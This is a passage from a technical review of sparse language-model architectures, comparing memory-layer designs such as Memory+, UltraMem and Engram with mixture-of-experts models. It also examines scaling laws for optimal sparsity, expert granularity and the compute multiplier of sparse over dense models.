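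| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| MoE | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| Memory+, 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory+, 64 million entries | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense, 2 trillion tokens) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

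With the largest table, the model came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA using a tenth of the training compute but about twenty times as many stored parameters. It was further behind on NaturalQuestions.

The team also added a 64-billion-parameter memory to an 8-billion-parameter model. After a trillion training tokens, the memory raised the model's score from 63.6 to 68.2 on TriviaQA and from 59.7 to 63.0 on MMLU. One programming score rose by 1.8 points and another fell by 2.0. The MMLU gain was 8.8 points after 200 billion tokens but 3.3 after a trillion, so part of the benefit may be that the model learns facts sooner, which matters less in a long training run.

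In a smaller model, six memory layers gave a worse loss than three with a table of the same size, because each added memory layer replaced an FFN.

The MoE in these tests looks weak, since it scored below the dense model on TriviaQA despite having almost three times the parameters. It had only four experts at this size. During training, the router picked tokens for each expert, but during testing it picked one expert for each token, and this mismatch may have reduced the model's accuracy.

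A later comparison favoured mixture-of-experts instead. In *UltraMemV2*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, trained Memory+ and the 64-expert OLMoE on the same 500 billion tokens. Each model had 1.2 billion total parameters, about 227 million of them active. OLMoE averaged 54.6 over nine benchmarks and Memory+ averaged 52.8. The ByteDance group was promoting its own memory design, a rival to Memory+, but had no obvious reason to favour OLMoE.

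That rival design started with UltraMem, which *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (Huang, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced to fix a weakness of product keys. Because an entry's score is the sum of its two half-key scores, the second-best entry always shares a half-key with the best one, so the retrieved entries are less varied than they could be. UltraMem gives each half-key two scores and combines them through a small learned matrix. It also splits the table into several smaller ones spread across the layers.

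UltraMem, with about 1.6 billion active parameters and 21 billion in total, had a validation loss of 2.24, compared with 2.30 for an MoE using 2 of 34 experts. It led by 6.8 points on TriviaQA but only 1.2 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The MoE was ahead at the smallest size, 151 million active parameters.

The 2025 paper concedes that this first version fell well short of MoE models with eight active experts. UltraMemV2 adds a memory layer to every transformer layer, keeps the FFNs as well, and replaces the plain values with entries similar to PEER's. Huang and colleagues compared it with SeedMoE, ByteDance's own MoE, at 2.5 billion active and 60 billion total parameters:

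| | SeedMoE, after pretraining | UltraMemV2, after pretraining | SeedMoE, after further training | UltraMemV2, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation loss | 1.869 | 1.855 | 1.796 | 1.770 |
| Knowledge | 73.1 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Reasoning | 72.5 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Code | 43.4 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 55.8 |

After the first 1.6 trillion tokens, the memory model had the lower loss but did worse on everything except knowledge, so loss alone would have been a poor guide to which model was better at that stage. Training on another 250 billion tokens of high-quality data closed the gaps.

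The paper also reports large gains on long documents, but in that comparison the MoE had only half the total parameters. Even so, the MoE scored about twice as high on questions that require combining several pieces of a document (34.8 against 17.7).

Reading more values per layer helped more than storing more of them. After the further training, a 60-billion-parameter version that read 768 values per layer averaged 69.1 on the main benchmarks, while a 120-billion-parameter version that read 256 averaged 68.3.

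### Addresses taken from the text

Product keys and routers both select parameters using a vector that the model has just computed. Other designs take the address from the text itself. Jie and colleagues' *Mixture of Lookup Experts* (2025) trains experts whose only input is the token's embedding, rather than the vector that attention has mixed with context. Each expert therefore has only one possible output per vocabulary entry, so after training the developer can compute all the outputs once and store them in a table. The model then looks up these outputs instead of running the experts, and a router weights them using the context.

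At the example layer's width, each expert's table would hold 206 million numbers, as many as the embedding table and more than the FFN it replaces. During training, all the experts still run on every token, so the method reduces the compute needed to use a model, but not to train it.

Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University, uses lookup during training too. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, index its table by the last two and the last three tokens. A single token is often ambiguous, but a pair or triple can identify a name or a stock phrase. The paper's example is "Diana, Princess of Wales", which an ordinary model takes several layers to recognize.

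Engram merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which leaves a vocabulary of about 99,000 entries. These can form nearly ten billion pairs and about a thousand trillion triples, too many for a table to give each its own row. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a pair or triple into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row number, so the module applies eight different hash functions to each phrase and joins the retrieved vectors together. Two phrases that share a row under one function will rarely do so under all eight.

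The retrieved vector e takes no account of anything before those few tokens, so it may not fit the passage. Engram compares it with the model's current vector h and computes a gate between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W e) / √d)

W is a learned matrix, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the model's width. When the retrieved vector conflicts with the context, α is close to zero and the vector has little effect.

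### Dividing a parameter budget between experts and tables

Cheng and colleagues then asked how a designer with a fixed number of inactive parameters should divide them. They gave a share ρ of the N − Nₐ inactive parameters to experts and the rest to Engram:

- experts: ρ (N − Nₐ)
- tables: (1 − ρ)(N − Nₐ)

Training compute and both parameter counts stayed fixed as ρ varied. In models with 9.9 billion total and 1 billion active parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone (ρ = 100%) to a minimum of 1.7109 at ρ of about 80%. It rose again at lower ρ and was near the experts-only level at about 40%. Smaller models, trained with a third of the compute, also had their lowest loss at ρ of 75–80%. All the models had about ten times as many total parameters as active ones, so these runs can't show whether the same split is best for much sparser models such as Trinity Large.

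The team tested the rule on larger models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on 262 billion tokens. To make room for the table in Engram-27B, they cut the routed experts in each layer from 72 to 55. Engram-40B has the same number of experts and a bigger table.

| | Dense-4B | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
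| Parameters in lookup tables | none | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

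Going from dense to MoE lowered the loss by 0.134, and moving a quarter of the inactive parameters into tables lowered it by another 0.012. Engram therefore refines the MoE design but is far from replacing it. Some of the benchmark gains could also be due to chance. The three-point gain on HumanEval is about five of its 164 problems, and most of that gain vanished in the larger model.

Surprisingly, the gain on BBH was larger than the gain on TriviaQA. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table saves the early layers from assembling common phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support, they found that the vectors at layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled those at about layer 12 of MoE-27B. When they switched the table off in the trained model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 93% of its score on a reading test. Since the full model beat the MoE by only two points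 on TriviaQA, most of the facts in the table seem to be ones that the experts would otherwise have stored. However, the model had never trained without its table, so switching it off may have lowered the scores for reasons other than the lost facts.

### Retrieving and computing

The designs differ in how they choose parameters and in what they do with them afterwards:

| Design | What determines the choice | What the layer fetches | What it does with the token |
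|---|---|---|---|
| MoE | the current vector | whole feed-forward networks | runs it through each network |
| Product-key memory | the current vector | single vectors | only weights the vectors |
| PEER | the current vector | pairs of vectors | one small computation per pair |
| Mixture of Lookup Experts | the current token | stored expert outputs | only weights the outputs |
| Engram | the last two or three tokens | single vectors | only gates the result |

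An expert can respond quite differently to two tokens because each token passes through thousands of inner units. A memory entry always supplies the same vector, and only its weight varies. That is enough to store an association, such as a country and its capital, but a calculation with many possible inputs would need an entry for each case. This fits the results from Meta and ByteDance, where factual recall improved the most, and explains why all the successful designs keep FFNs or experts alongside the memory.

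### Why scattered reads are slow

A memory layer does so little arithmetic that its speed depends almost entirely on how fast the chip can fetch data. A chip can use each weight it loads from a dense FFN for every token in the batch, but it uses a row of a memory table only for the few tokens that selected it. Each number fetched from the table is therefore often used in just one multiplication and one addition. A modern AI chip could do hundreds of FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

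The rows are also scattered across the table, which standard software handles badly. Berges and colleagues found that the usual PyTorch routine moved less than 400 gigabytes per second on a chip rated at 3,350, so they wrote their own, which reached 3,000. During training, many tokens may produce updates to the same row at once, and the program has to keep those updates from overwriting each other.

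Memory layers have an advantage when a model generates text for a modest number of users. Suppose 64 users each need one token. In the 64-expert layer with one expert active per token, random routing would use about 41 experts, so the chip would load 5.5 billion parameters. The product-key layer would load at most 8,192 rows, or 34 million parameters. Huang and colleagues found that UltraMem ran up to six times as fast as an equally large MoE, with the biggest difference at a batch size of 64. They estimate that the two designs load equal amounts only when a batch reaches tens of thousands of tokens, as in training.

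Engram can also hide the delay because its addresses depend only on the text, so the system can start fetching rows before the model reaches the layer that uses them. Cheng and colleagues placed a 100-billion-parameter table in the host computer's memory, outside the AI chip, and attached it to a dense model with 8 billion parameters, which reduced throughput by 2.8%. They did not run this test on an MoE model, where the transfers would compete with traffic between experts.

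### Use in released models

MoE layers are standard in large models, while most of the public evidence on memory layers comes from research models. Berges and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their layers still needed substantial engineering before large-scale production use. The Engram models were trained on 262 billion tokens, compared with 17 trillion for Trinity Large. UltraMemV2, trained on up to 4.4 trillion, is closer to commercial scale. Another obstacle, according to *Memory Grafting* (2026), is that learning a large memory from scratch takes a lot of pretraining compute, however little each lookup uses.

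Gemma 3n, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2025 for phones and laptops, uses a simple form of lookup. Each layer has an extra embedding table, indexed by the current token, that a device can keep outside the accelerator's memory. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their architectures, so it is not publicly known whether those models use lookup.

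## How sparse should a model be at a fixed training budget?

If total parameters are unlimited, published scaling laws predict that loss at a given training compute keeps falling as the model gets sparser, meaning that a larger share of its parameters is idle. If memory limits the model's total size, there is a best sparsity, which is higher for larger models and lower for larger training budgets. The laws based on runs that varied sparsity directly used about a thousandth of the compute of a large model today, so the direction of these results is better established than the numbers.

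### Early laws and the fading of routing gains

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text and varied the size of the base model, N, and the number of experts, E. Their basic formula is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N · log E + d

The last product matters most because, without it, doubling the number of experts would lower the loss by the same percentage in a small model and a large one. The fitted c was positive and b was negative, so the effect of extra experts, b + c log N, shrinks as the base model grows and reaches zero where log N = −b/c. Clark and colleagues therefore predicted that routing would stop helping in very large models.

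Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues challenged this in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024). They varied the length of training and the granularity G, the number of times smaller each expert is than a full-sized FFN:

L = (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β + c

Finer experts reduce the size penalty by the same proportion at every N, so they keep helping for as long as added size does. The team found that MoE models beat dense ones at any compute budget when granularity and training length are suitable. They attributed the earlier result partly to its use of a fixed number of training tokens and a fixed expert size. A large base model trained on the same text as a small one has too little data for its size, and adding experts does little to fix that.

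Neither law determines how sparse a model should be. Abnar and colleagues point out that such studies usually fixed the other settings that determine the compute per token, such as the number of active experts. They varied total parameters and sparsity separately in their own experiments.

### Comparing models at equal compute

Abnar's team used an isoFLOP design, in which all the models in a group use the same number of training FLOPs. For each of five budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs, the team trained models of different sizes at sparsities of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98%. A model with fewer active parameters uses fewer FLOPs per token, so it trained on more tokens.

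Sparsity, S, here counts idle experts instead of idle parameters, so the share of active parameters is only roughly 1 − S.

For each budget, the team fitted the loss as a quadratic function of log N, −log(1 − S) and their product, where N is model size and S is sparsity. At a given sparsity, the loss falls and then rises as the model gets larger, as it does in dense models. The minimum loss keeps falling as sparsity increases. The team also fitted a separate curve for each combination of sparsity and budget, and found the same trends.

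They then combined the budgets in one formula:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

The fitted values are a = 16,612.5, b = 5,455.67, c = 0.4598, d = 17.26, e = 0.94, α = 0.5962, β = 0.3954, γ = 0.1595, δ = 0.1603 and λ = −0.1666. The terms work as follows:

- **a/N^α** is a penalty for having few total parameters. It falls quickly with size, from 0.07 at one billion parameters to 0.02 at ten billion.
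- **b/D^β** is the data penalty from the dense law.
- **c/(1 − S)^λ** looks like a penalty for sparsity, but λ is negative, so the term gets smaller as sparsity rises. It is 0.46 for a dense model, 0.31 at 90% sparsity and 0.24 at 98%.
- **d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)** is in effect a penalty for having few active parameters. Since δ and γ are almost equal, the term depends on (1 − S)N, which is roughly the active parameter count.
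- **e** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters, data and sparsity.

If a designer adds idle experts while keeping the active parameters and training tokens fixed, the first and third terms fall and the second and fourth hardly change. In the formula, idle parameters have no other benefit. If total size is fixed instead, higher sparsity means fewer active parameters, so the fourth term rises and works against the gains.

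### When total size is free to grow

The table shows the formula's predictions for a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the largest the team used. For each sparsity S, it gives the model size with the lowest predicted loss, treating 1 − S as the active share of all parameters.

| Idle experts | Best total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 68 billion | 2.275 |
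| 50% | 4.3 billion | 2.2 billion | 77 billion | 2.210 |
| 90% | 18 billion | 1.8 billion | 92 billion | 2.095 |
| 98% | 83 billion | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 2.014 |

The best model at 98% sparsity stores over thirty times as many parameters as the best dense model but uses about a third fewer for each token, so it can train on more tokens with the same compute.

Abnar and colleagues found that the slope of loss against sparsity was about the same at all five budgets. This is evidence against the idea that the gains from sparsity shrink with scale, although the largest budget was only 33 times the smallest.

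The formula is less reliable at high sparsity. The team left the runs at 98% sparsity out of the fit and used them as a test. The formula explained 99% of the variation in loss among the runs it was fitted to, but 68% among the held-out ones. The mean squared error on the held-out runs was 0.0058, or a typical error of about 0.08, which is as large as the predicted gain from 90% to 98% sparsity in the table. The measured losses do fall over this range, but the formula is a weak guide to the size of the gain beyond 95%. Many recent models are sparser than that, including Trinity Large, which leaves 98.4% of its routed experts idle.

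At very small scale, sparsity does not always help. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, trained models with at most about 25 million active parameters. In layers with at most eight experts per active expert, loss rose with a measure of how many expert combinations the router could choose. That measure also rises with the number of active experts, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. With four active experts, however, increasing the total from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37.

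### When total size is fixed

If the chips can only hold a model of a certain size, making it sparser means using fewer parameters per token and training on more tokens. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the formula gives a one-billion-parameter model a loss of 2.30 if it is dense, 2.28 at 62% sparsity and 2.48 at 98%. At 98% sparsity, only about 20 million parameters are active, and the budget would allow over eight trillion training tokens, far more than so few active parameters could use well.

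A dense ten-billion-parameter model has the opposite problem. The same budget covers only 17 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Making it sparser frees compute for more text, and the predicted loss drops from 2.35 to about 2.10 at 94% sparsity. The best sparsity depends on both size and budget:

| Total parameters | Best sparsity at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Best sparsity at 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
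| 1 billion | 87% | 62% |
| 10 billion | 98% | 94% |

A larger training budget lowers the best sparsity because the model already has plenty of training tokens, and each additional token helps less. The extra compute is better used to run more of the model for each token.

The paper's discussion section contains the opposite claim, that the best sparsity for a given size increases with the budget. This appears to be a mistake, since it decreases according to the paper's results section, appendix and fitted formula.

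The formula and the fitted surfaces disagree for small models, and the surfaces are the safer guide below a billion parameters. The surfaces favor dense models up to about 500 million parameters at most of the budgets tested, but the formula gives a best sparsity of about 77% for a 500-million-parameter model at 10²⁰ FLOPs. A later paper, *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also found the formula reasonably accurate for large models but well off for small ones.

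These results matter for companies that train far beyond the compute-optimal point. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens with about 12 billion active parameters, or roughly 1,400 tokens per active parameter. If its total size was fixed in advance, the formula would favour using more of the model per token and training on less text. But a less sparse model takes more compute to run, and neither the formula nor the isoFLOP comparison accounts for that.

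### More tokens for each active parameter

In the table where total size is free, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises from 28 in the dense model to 60 at 98% sparsity. This is because the penalty for having few total parameters, a/N^α, shrinks as sparsity rises. In the best dense model it adds 0.041 to the loss, so enlarging the model reduces two size penalties at once. At 98% sparsity, the idle experts have already reduced it to 0.005, so enlarging the model helps less and more of the budget should go to training tokens.

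Ludziejewski and colleagues found the same tendency in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025). For a given number of experts, their law has the shape of the dense one, with active parameters in place of total parameters:

L = m/Nₐ^μ + n/D^ν + c

The exponents change with the number of experts. Zoubeirou a Mayaki lists them, along with the compute-optimal training lengths:

| Experts | Exponent for active parameters (μ) | Exponent for training tokens (ν) |
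|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.173 | 0.219 |
| 16 | 0.162 | 0.249 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.265 |

Going from 1 to 16 experts raises the best number of tokens per active parameter by a factor of about 4.5 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but by a factor of only 3.0 at 10²¹ FLOPs.

The exponents explain why the factor shrinks. Minimising the loss at a fixed budget C gives

Nₐ ∝ C^(ν/(μ+ν)) and D ∝ C^(μ/(μ+ν))

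With one expert, the optimal number of active parameters grows as C^0.52 and the number of tokens as C^0.48, where C is training compute. This is close to the equal split in the Chinchilla law. With 16 experts, the exponents are 0.61 and 0.39, so as budgets grow, the sparse model should put more of the additional compute into active parameters than the dense model does. Its ratio of tokens to active parameters therefore moves back towards the dense model's, and the factor separating the two ratios shrinks by about a third for every tenfold increase in compute.

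The formula from Abnar and colleagues, based on different experiments, predicts that leaving 15 of 16 experts idle raises the best ratio by a factor of 2.9 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 2.0 at 10²¹. The size of the effect differs between the two laws, but as compute increases, it shrinks by almost the same proportion in both.

The two formulas give different predictions at much larger budgets. If the exponents of Ludziejewski and colleagues held indefinitely, the factor would reach 1 at about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly Chinchilla's training budget, and above that sparse models would need fewer tokens per active parameter than dense ones. Under the other formula, the factor approaches 1 without crossing it and is still about 1.1 at 10²⁴ FLOPs. No experiment in either study comes close to these budgets. Still, applying the factor of 4.5 from the smaller budget to a frontier model would be a mistake.

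### Granularity and shared experts

A designer who has settled on total and active parameters still has to decide how to divide them. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, to include these choices in a single law. They varied five quantities: total parameters N, active parameters Nₐ, training tokens D, the number of active experts K (including shared ones), and the fraction q of those active experts that are shared. With rounded constants, the result is

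A = 0.158K + 7.24/K + 5.14q² − 3.24q

L = A × (1/N^α + 0.0013/Nₐ^α + 0.045 Nₐ/N) + 38.1/N^α + 27,129/D^β + 31.1/Nₐ^α + 1.82

where α is 0.238 and β is 0.469. The factor A contains the choices about the experts, and the bracket after it determines how much they matter for a model of a given size.

Since Nₐ is fixed, a higher K means more but narrower active experts. The term 7.24/K falls as the layer gains more possible combinations of experts, while 0.158K rises as the experts become too narrow to work well. Their sum is lowest at K = √(7.24/0.158), or about 7. The minimum for the shared fraction is at q = 3.24/(2 × 5.14), or about 31%. Neither minimum depends on the model's size or the amount of training data.

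Krajewski and colleagues' formula has no such minimum, so finer experts always help in it. According to Zoubeirou a Mayaki, Tian and colleagues did find a stable best granularity in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). Two of the three laws thus suggest that experts can be made too fine. However, the Tencent experiments used at most 20 active experts, so they can't rule out designs such as PEER, which reads 128 one-neuron experts per token.

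The minimum is also very shallow. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, any number of active experts between about 4 and 11 gives a predicted loss within 0.001 of the best. Kimi K3 has 18 active experts, counting its two shared ones. Using 18 in a model the size of its predecessor, Kimi K2, which has a trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, would raise the predicted loss by only about 0.003. The law's average error on the validation loss is 0.006, so it can't resolve differences this small.

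The evidence for having some shared experts is stronger. In the experiments, models with shared experts clearly outperformed models without them, but the exact fraction of active experts that were shared made little difference. A fraction between 13% and 31% raises the loss by less than 0.001 in most model settings the team considered, so with seven active experts, one or two should be shared. Some well-known models, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss, have no shared experts.

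### Why one law recommends much denser models

Zhao and colleagues also calculate a theoretically optimal activation ratio, which falls from 43% for a model with about 20 billion parameters to 20% for one with a trillion. Kimi K2 uses 3.2% of its parameters per token, so by this calculation it is far too sparse.

But the calculation holds the number of training tokens fixed, not the compute. A trillion-parameter model with 20% of its parameters active needs over six times as much training compute as Kimi K2 would on the same text. The result is therefore the activation ratio that gives the lowest loss when compute is not a constraint. Even then, a fully dense model isn't optimal, because the team raised Nₐ by widening the experts and kept N constant by reducing their number. At a high activation ratio, this leaves the router with few experts to choose from.

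To account for the compute that active parameters use, the team raises Nₐ in steps of 1% of total parameters and stops when a step lowers the loss by less than a threshold. For the models they examined, a threshold of 0.001 gives activation ratios of 11–22%, and one of 0.005 gives 5–9%. The recommended ratio therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary threshold.

An appendix gives a formula for the loss at fixed compute. For a trillion-parameter model, the best activation ratio under this formula is about 5% at 10²⁴ FLOPs and 12% at 10²⁵. So sparsity should fall as the budget grows, as in the law of Abnar and colleagues.

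Neither law can set an upper limit on a model's total size when that size is free to vary, because neither accounts for storing the parameters or moving data between chips. In the Tencent formula, every term that contains N gets smaller as N grows, so adding parameters always lowers the loss if active parameters and training tokens stay the same.

Abnar's formula and the Tencent formula give different estimates of how much inactive parameters help. For a model with 1.8 billion active parameters, increasing the total from 18 billion to 180 billion lowers the loss by about 0.11 under Abnar's formula and by 0.07 under the Tencent one. The two teams used different text, which may account for some of the difference.

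### Dividing the arithmetic between experts and attention

These laws treat active parameters as a single quantity, but attention and experts share them. Li and colleagues measured how to split the arithmetic. They define r as the FLOPs spent in experts divided by the FLOPs spent in attention. For six model sizes and four levels of sparsity, they held the compute per token constant and varied r from 0.2 to 1.5 by changing the widths of the two parts. The best ratio followed a power law in the training budget:

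r* = 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ (1 − S)^(−1.23) × C^β, with β = 0.24 (1 − S)^0.21

S again counts idle experts. Applied to the two ends of the tested range, the formula gives:

| Training budget | Best r at 82% sparsity | Best r at 98% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 1.8 | 1.3 |

At a training budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs, experts and attention should get about equal shares of the compute. As the budget grows, the experts' share should rise, but more slowly in very sparse models. A tenfold increase in compute raises the optimal ratio of expert to attention compute by about 47% at 82% sparsity and 29% at 98%. The proposed explanation is that compute spread over a larger fraction of the experts takes longer to reach diminishing returns.

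The method makes this trend look more regular than it does in the raw results. When the measured best ratio fell as compute rose, the researchers treated the fall as noise and chose another ratio if its loss was within 0.001 of the best. That rule can only move the data towards the expected increase. One value in the table, 1.8, is also outside the range of ratios tested.

The paper includes a formula for the loss itself, but the printed coefficients can't be correct. All of the formula's terms are positive and its constant alone is 13.7, so it always predicts a loss higher than the 11.8 a model would get by guessing at random among the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The allocation rule comes from a separate fit and does not depend on these coefficients.

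### How far the laws have to stretch

| Source | Largest runs used in the fit | Range of sparsity or activation |
|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | 10²¹ FLOPs | 0–95% of experts idle, with 98% held out |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3.4 billion total parameters, 50 billion tokens | 30 million to 2.2 billion active parameters |
| Li and colleagues | 5 billion total parameters, 10²¹ FLOPs | 82–98% of experts idle |

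Trinity Large used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of training compute, over a thousand times the largest budget in the table. Zhao and colleagues' law remained accurate when they checked it on models with up to 9 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They then applied it to Kimi K2, which is over a hundred times larger than the largest of those models. They note that most leading models fall within their recommended ranges, but this is weak support, since developers may have copied each other's settings or chosen them to save money.

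At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the allocation rule gives a best r of 3.6 for a model with 98% of its experts idle and 8.3 for one with 82% idle, but the experiments stopped at 1.5. Small errors in an exponent grow when extrapolated this far. Some direct evidence at larger sizes comes from experiments by Krajewski and colleagues (2025), cited by Zoubeirou a Mayaki. In those experiments, fine-grained MoE models with more than 50 billion parameters matched or beat dense models at similar or lower active compute. This supports using sparsity at that size but doesn't identify the best level.

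Larger experiments would not remove every source of error. Clark and colleagues trained models with up to hundreds of billions of total parameters, far more than those in the table, but their prediction about large models failed because they gave every model the same amount of training text. The newer laws also come from experiments that held some choices fixed. Abnar's team, for example, tried only two levels of granularity and trained its models close to the compute-optimal point, while commercial developers use much finer experts and train for far longer.

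## How much more compute would a dense model need to match a sparse one?

Published estimates range from 2 to more than 20 times as much compute. Some of the spread arises because the studies used different sparsity levels and budgets. But even at the same sparsity and budget, three scaling laws disagree by a factor of almost four. The largest direct comparison in these studies, between one sparse and one dense model, gave a factor of about 7.

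This factor is the compute multiplier, the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss:

multiplier = C(dense) / C(sparse)

Papers use different names for how much more compute a dense model would need to match a sparse one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) calls it compute-equivalent gain, and *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen et al., 2025) calls it efficiency leverage.

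### Reading the multiplier off a plot

On a plot of loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the best dense models form a falling curve that gradually flattens. The best sparse models form a second curve below it, so the dense curve reaches the same loss further to the right. The multiplier is the compute the dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the sparse model needs.

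The formula from Abnar and colleagues gives points for such a plot. Each entry is the lowest predicted loss when model size is free to vary:

| Training FLOPs | Dense | 1 in 8 experts active | 1 in 32 experts active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.589 | 2.380 | 2.293 |
| 10²¹ | 2.275 | 2.109 | 2.034 |
| 10²² | 2.056 | 1.909 | 1.839 |

With one expert in eight active, the sparse model reaches a loss of 2.380 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The dense curve reaches the same loss at 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so a dense model needs 4.2 times as much compute. When the sparse model has one expert in 32 active, the dense model needs 8.5 times as much.

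Because the curves are so shallow, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the multiplier. Near 10²¹ FLOPs, a dense model needs about 9% more compute to lower its loss by 0.01. The formula's typical error on the runs used to fit it is 0.024, equivalent to a difference of over 20% in compute. On the sparsest runs, the error is about 0.08, equivalent to a factor of two in compute.

### Where the estimates come from

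The highest estimates come from the fine-grained scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues.

| Source | Multiplier | Experts active | Training FLOPs of the sparse model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | not specified | any | taken from earlier literature |
| Abnar and colleagues | 4.2 | 1 in 8 | 10²⁰ | fitted formula |
| Abnar and colleagues | 8.5 | 1 in 32 | 10²⁰ | fitted formula |
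| Tian and colleagues | 7.1 | 13 in 385 | 5 × 10²¹ | one pair of trained models |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 1 in 64 | 10²⁰ | fitted formula |
| Krajewski and colleagues | over 40 | 1 in 64 | over 10²⁵ | extrapolation |

The figure of 2 is a placeholder that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature and applied at every scale. They measured the gains from many changes to language models, but found mixture-of-experts hard to evaluate cleanly in their own transformers, which had at most 29 million parameters.

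Abnar and colleagues do not give a multiplier. Online discussions of AI progress cite an informal reading of the plots in their appendix, in which the multiplier is about 3 with one expert in eight active and 6 with one in 30. These values are lower than the formula's, but the difference corresponds to only about 0.04 in loss, less than twice the formula's typical error.

Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, set out to measure the multiplier directly. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total from 2 to 256, so the compute per token stayed the same. At every budget up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the loss fell as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share tested, 0.8%. They summarised the results in a law for the multiplier itself:

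multiplier = (A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²)

A is the share of experts that are active, C is training compute, and G is granularity, defined here as twice the model's width divided by the width of an expert. The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for C and base 2 for G reproduce its predictions. The exponent is negative at the budgets tested, so the multiplier rises as A falls. The added 0.0163 makes the returns to sparsity diminish. At 10²² FLOPs and a granularity of 12, the multiplier can't exceed about 14, however sparse the model.

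The team then tested the law with a larger pair of models. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.855 billion are active, and the dense model has 6.11 billion. The team trained both on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about 7.1 times as much training compute (6.11/0.855). Their final losses differed by about 0.01, but the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. The sparse model has the lower loss in the introduction, but only nearly matches the dense one in the account of the training run. On a broad set of benchmarks, the sparse model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0, although the sparse model's individual results ranged from 16 points above the dense model's to 12 points below.

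Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to over 100 smaller runs. Their main sparse models all activated one expert in 64, or the equivalent with finer experts, and had between 129 million and 3.7 billion total parameters. In their architecture, one parameter in 43 is active, so the largest of these models used about 86 million per token. Training that model on 130 billion tokens, the most they report, would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The estimate of 20 therefore applies to a compute budget slightly larger than any of their sparse runs used, and the estimate of over 40 applies to budgets more than 100,000 times larger than those runs.

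### The same sparsity and the same budget

Some of the disagreement disappears when the laws describe the same model. The table gives the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOPs according to each law, with a granularity of 12 for the one from Tian and colleagues:

| Experts active | Tian and colleagues | Abnar and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 2.6 | 4.2 | not covered |
| 1 in 32 | 4.5 | 8.5 | not covered |
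| 1 in 64 | 5.5 | 11 | 20 |

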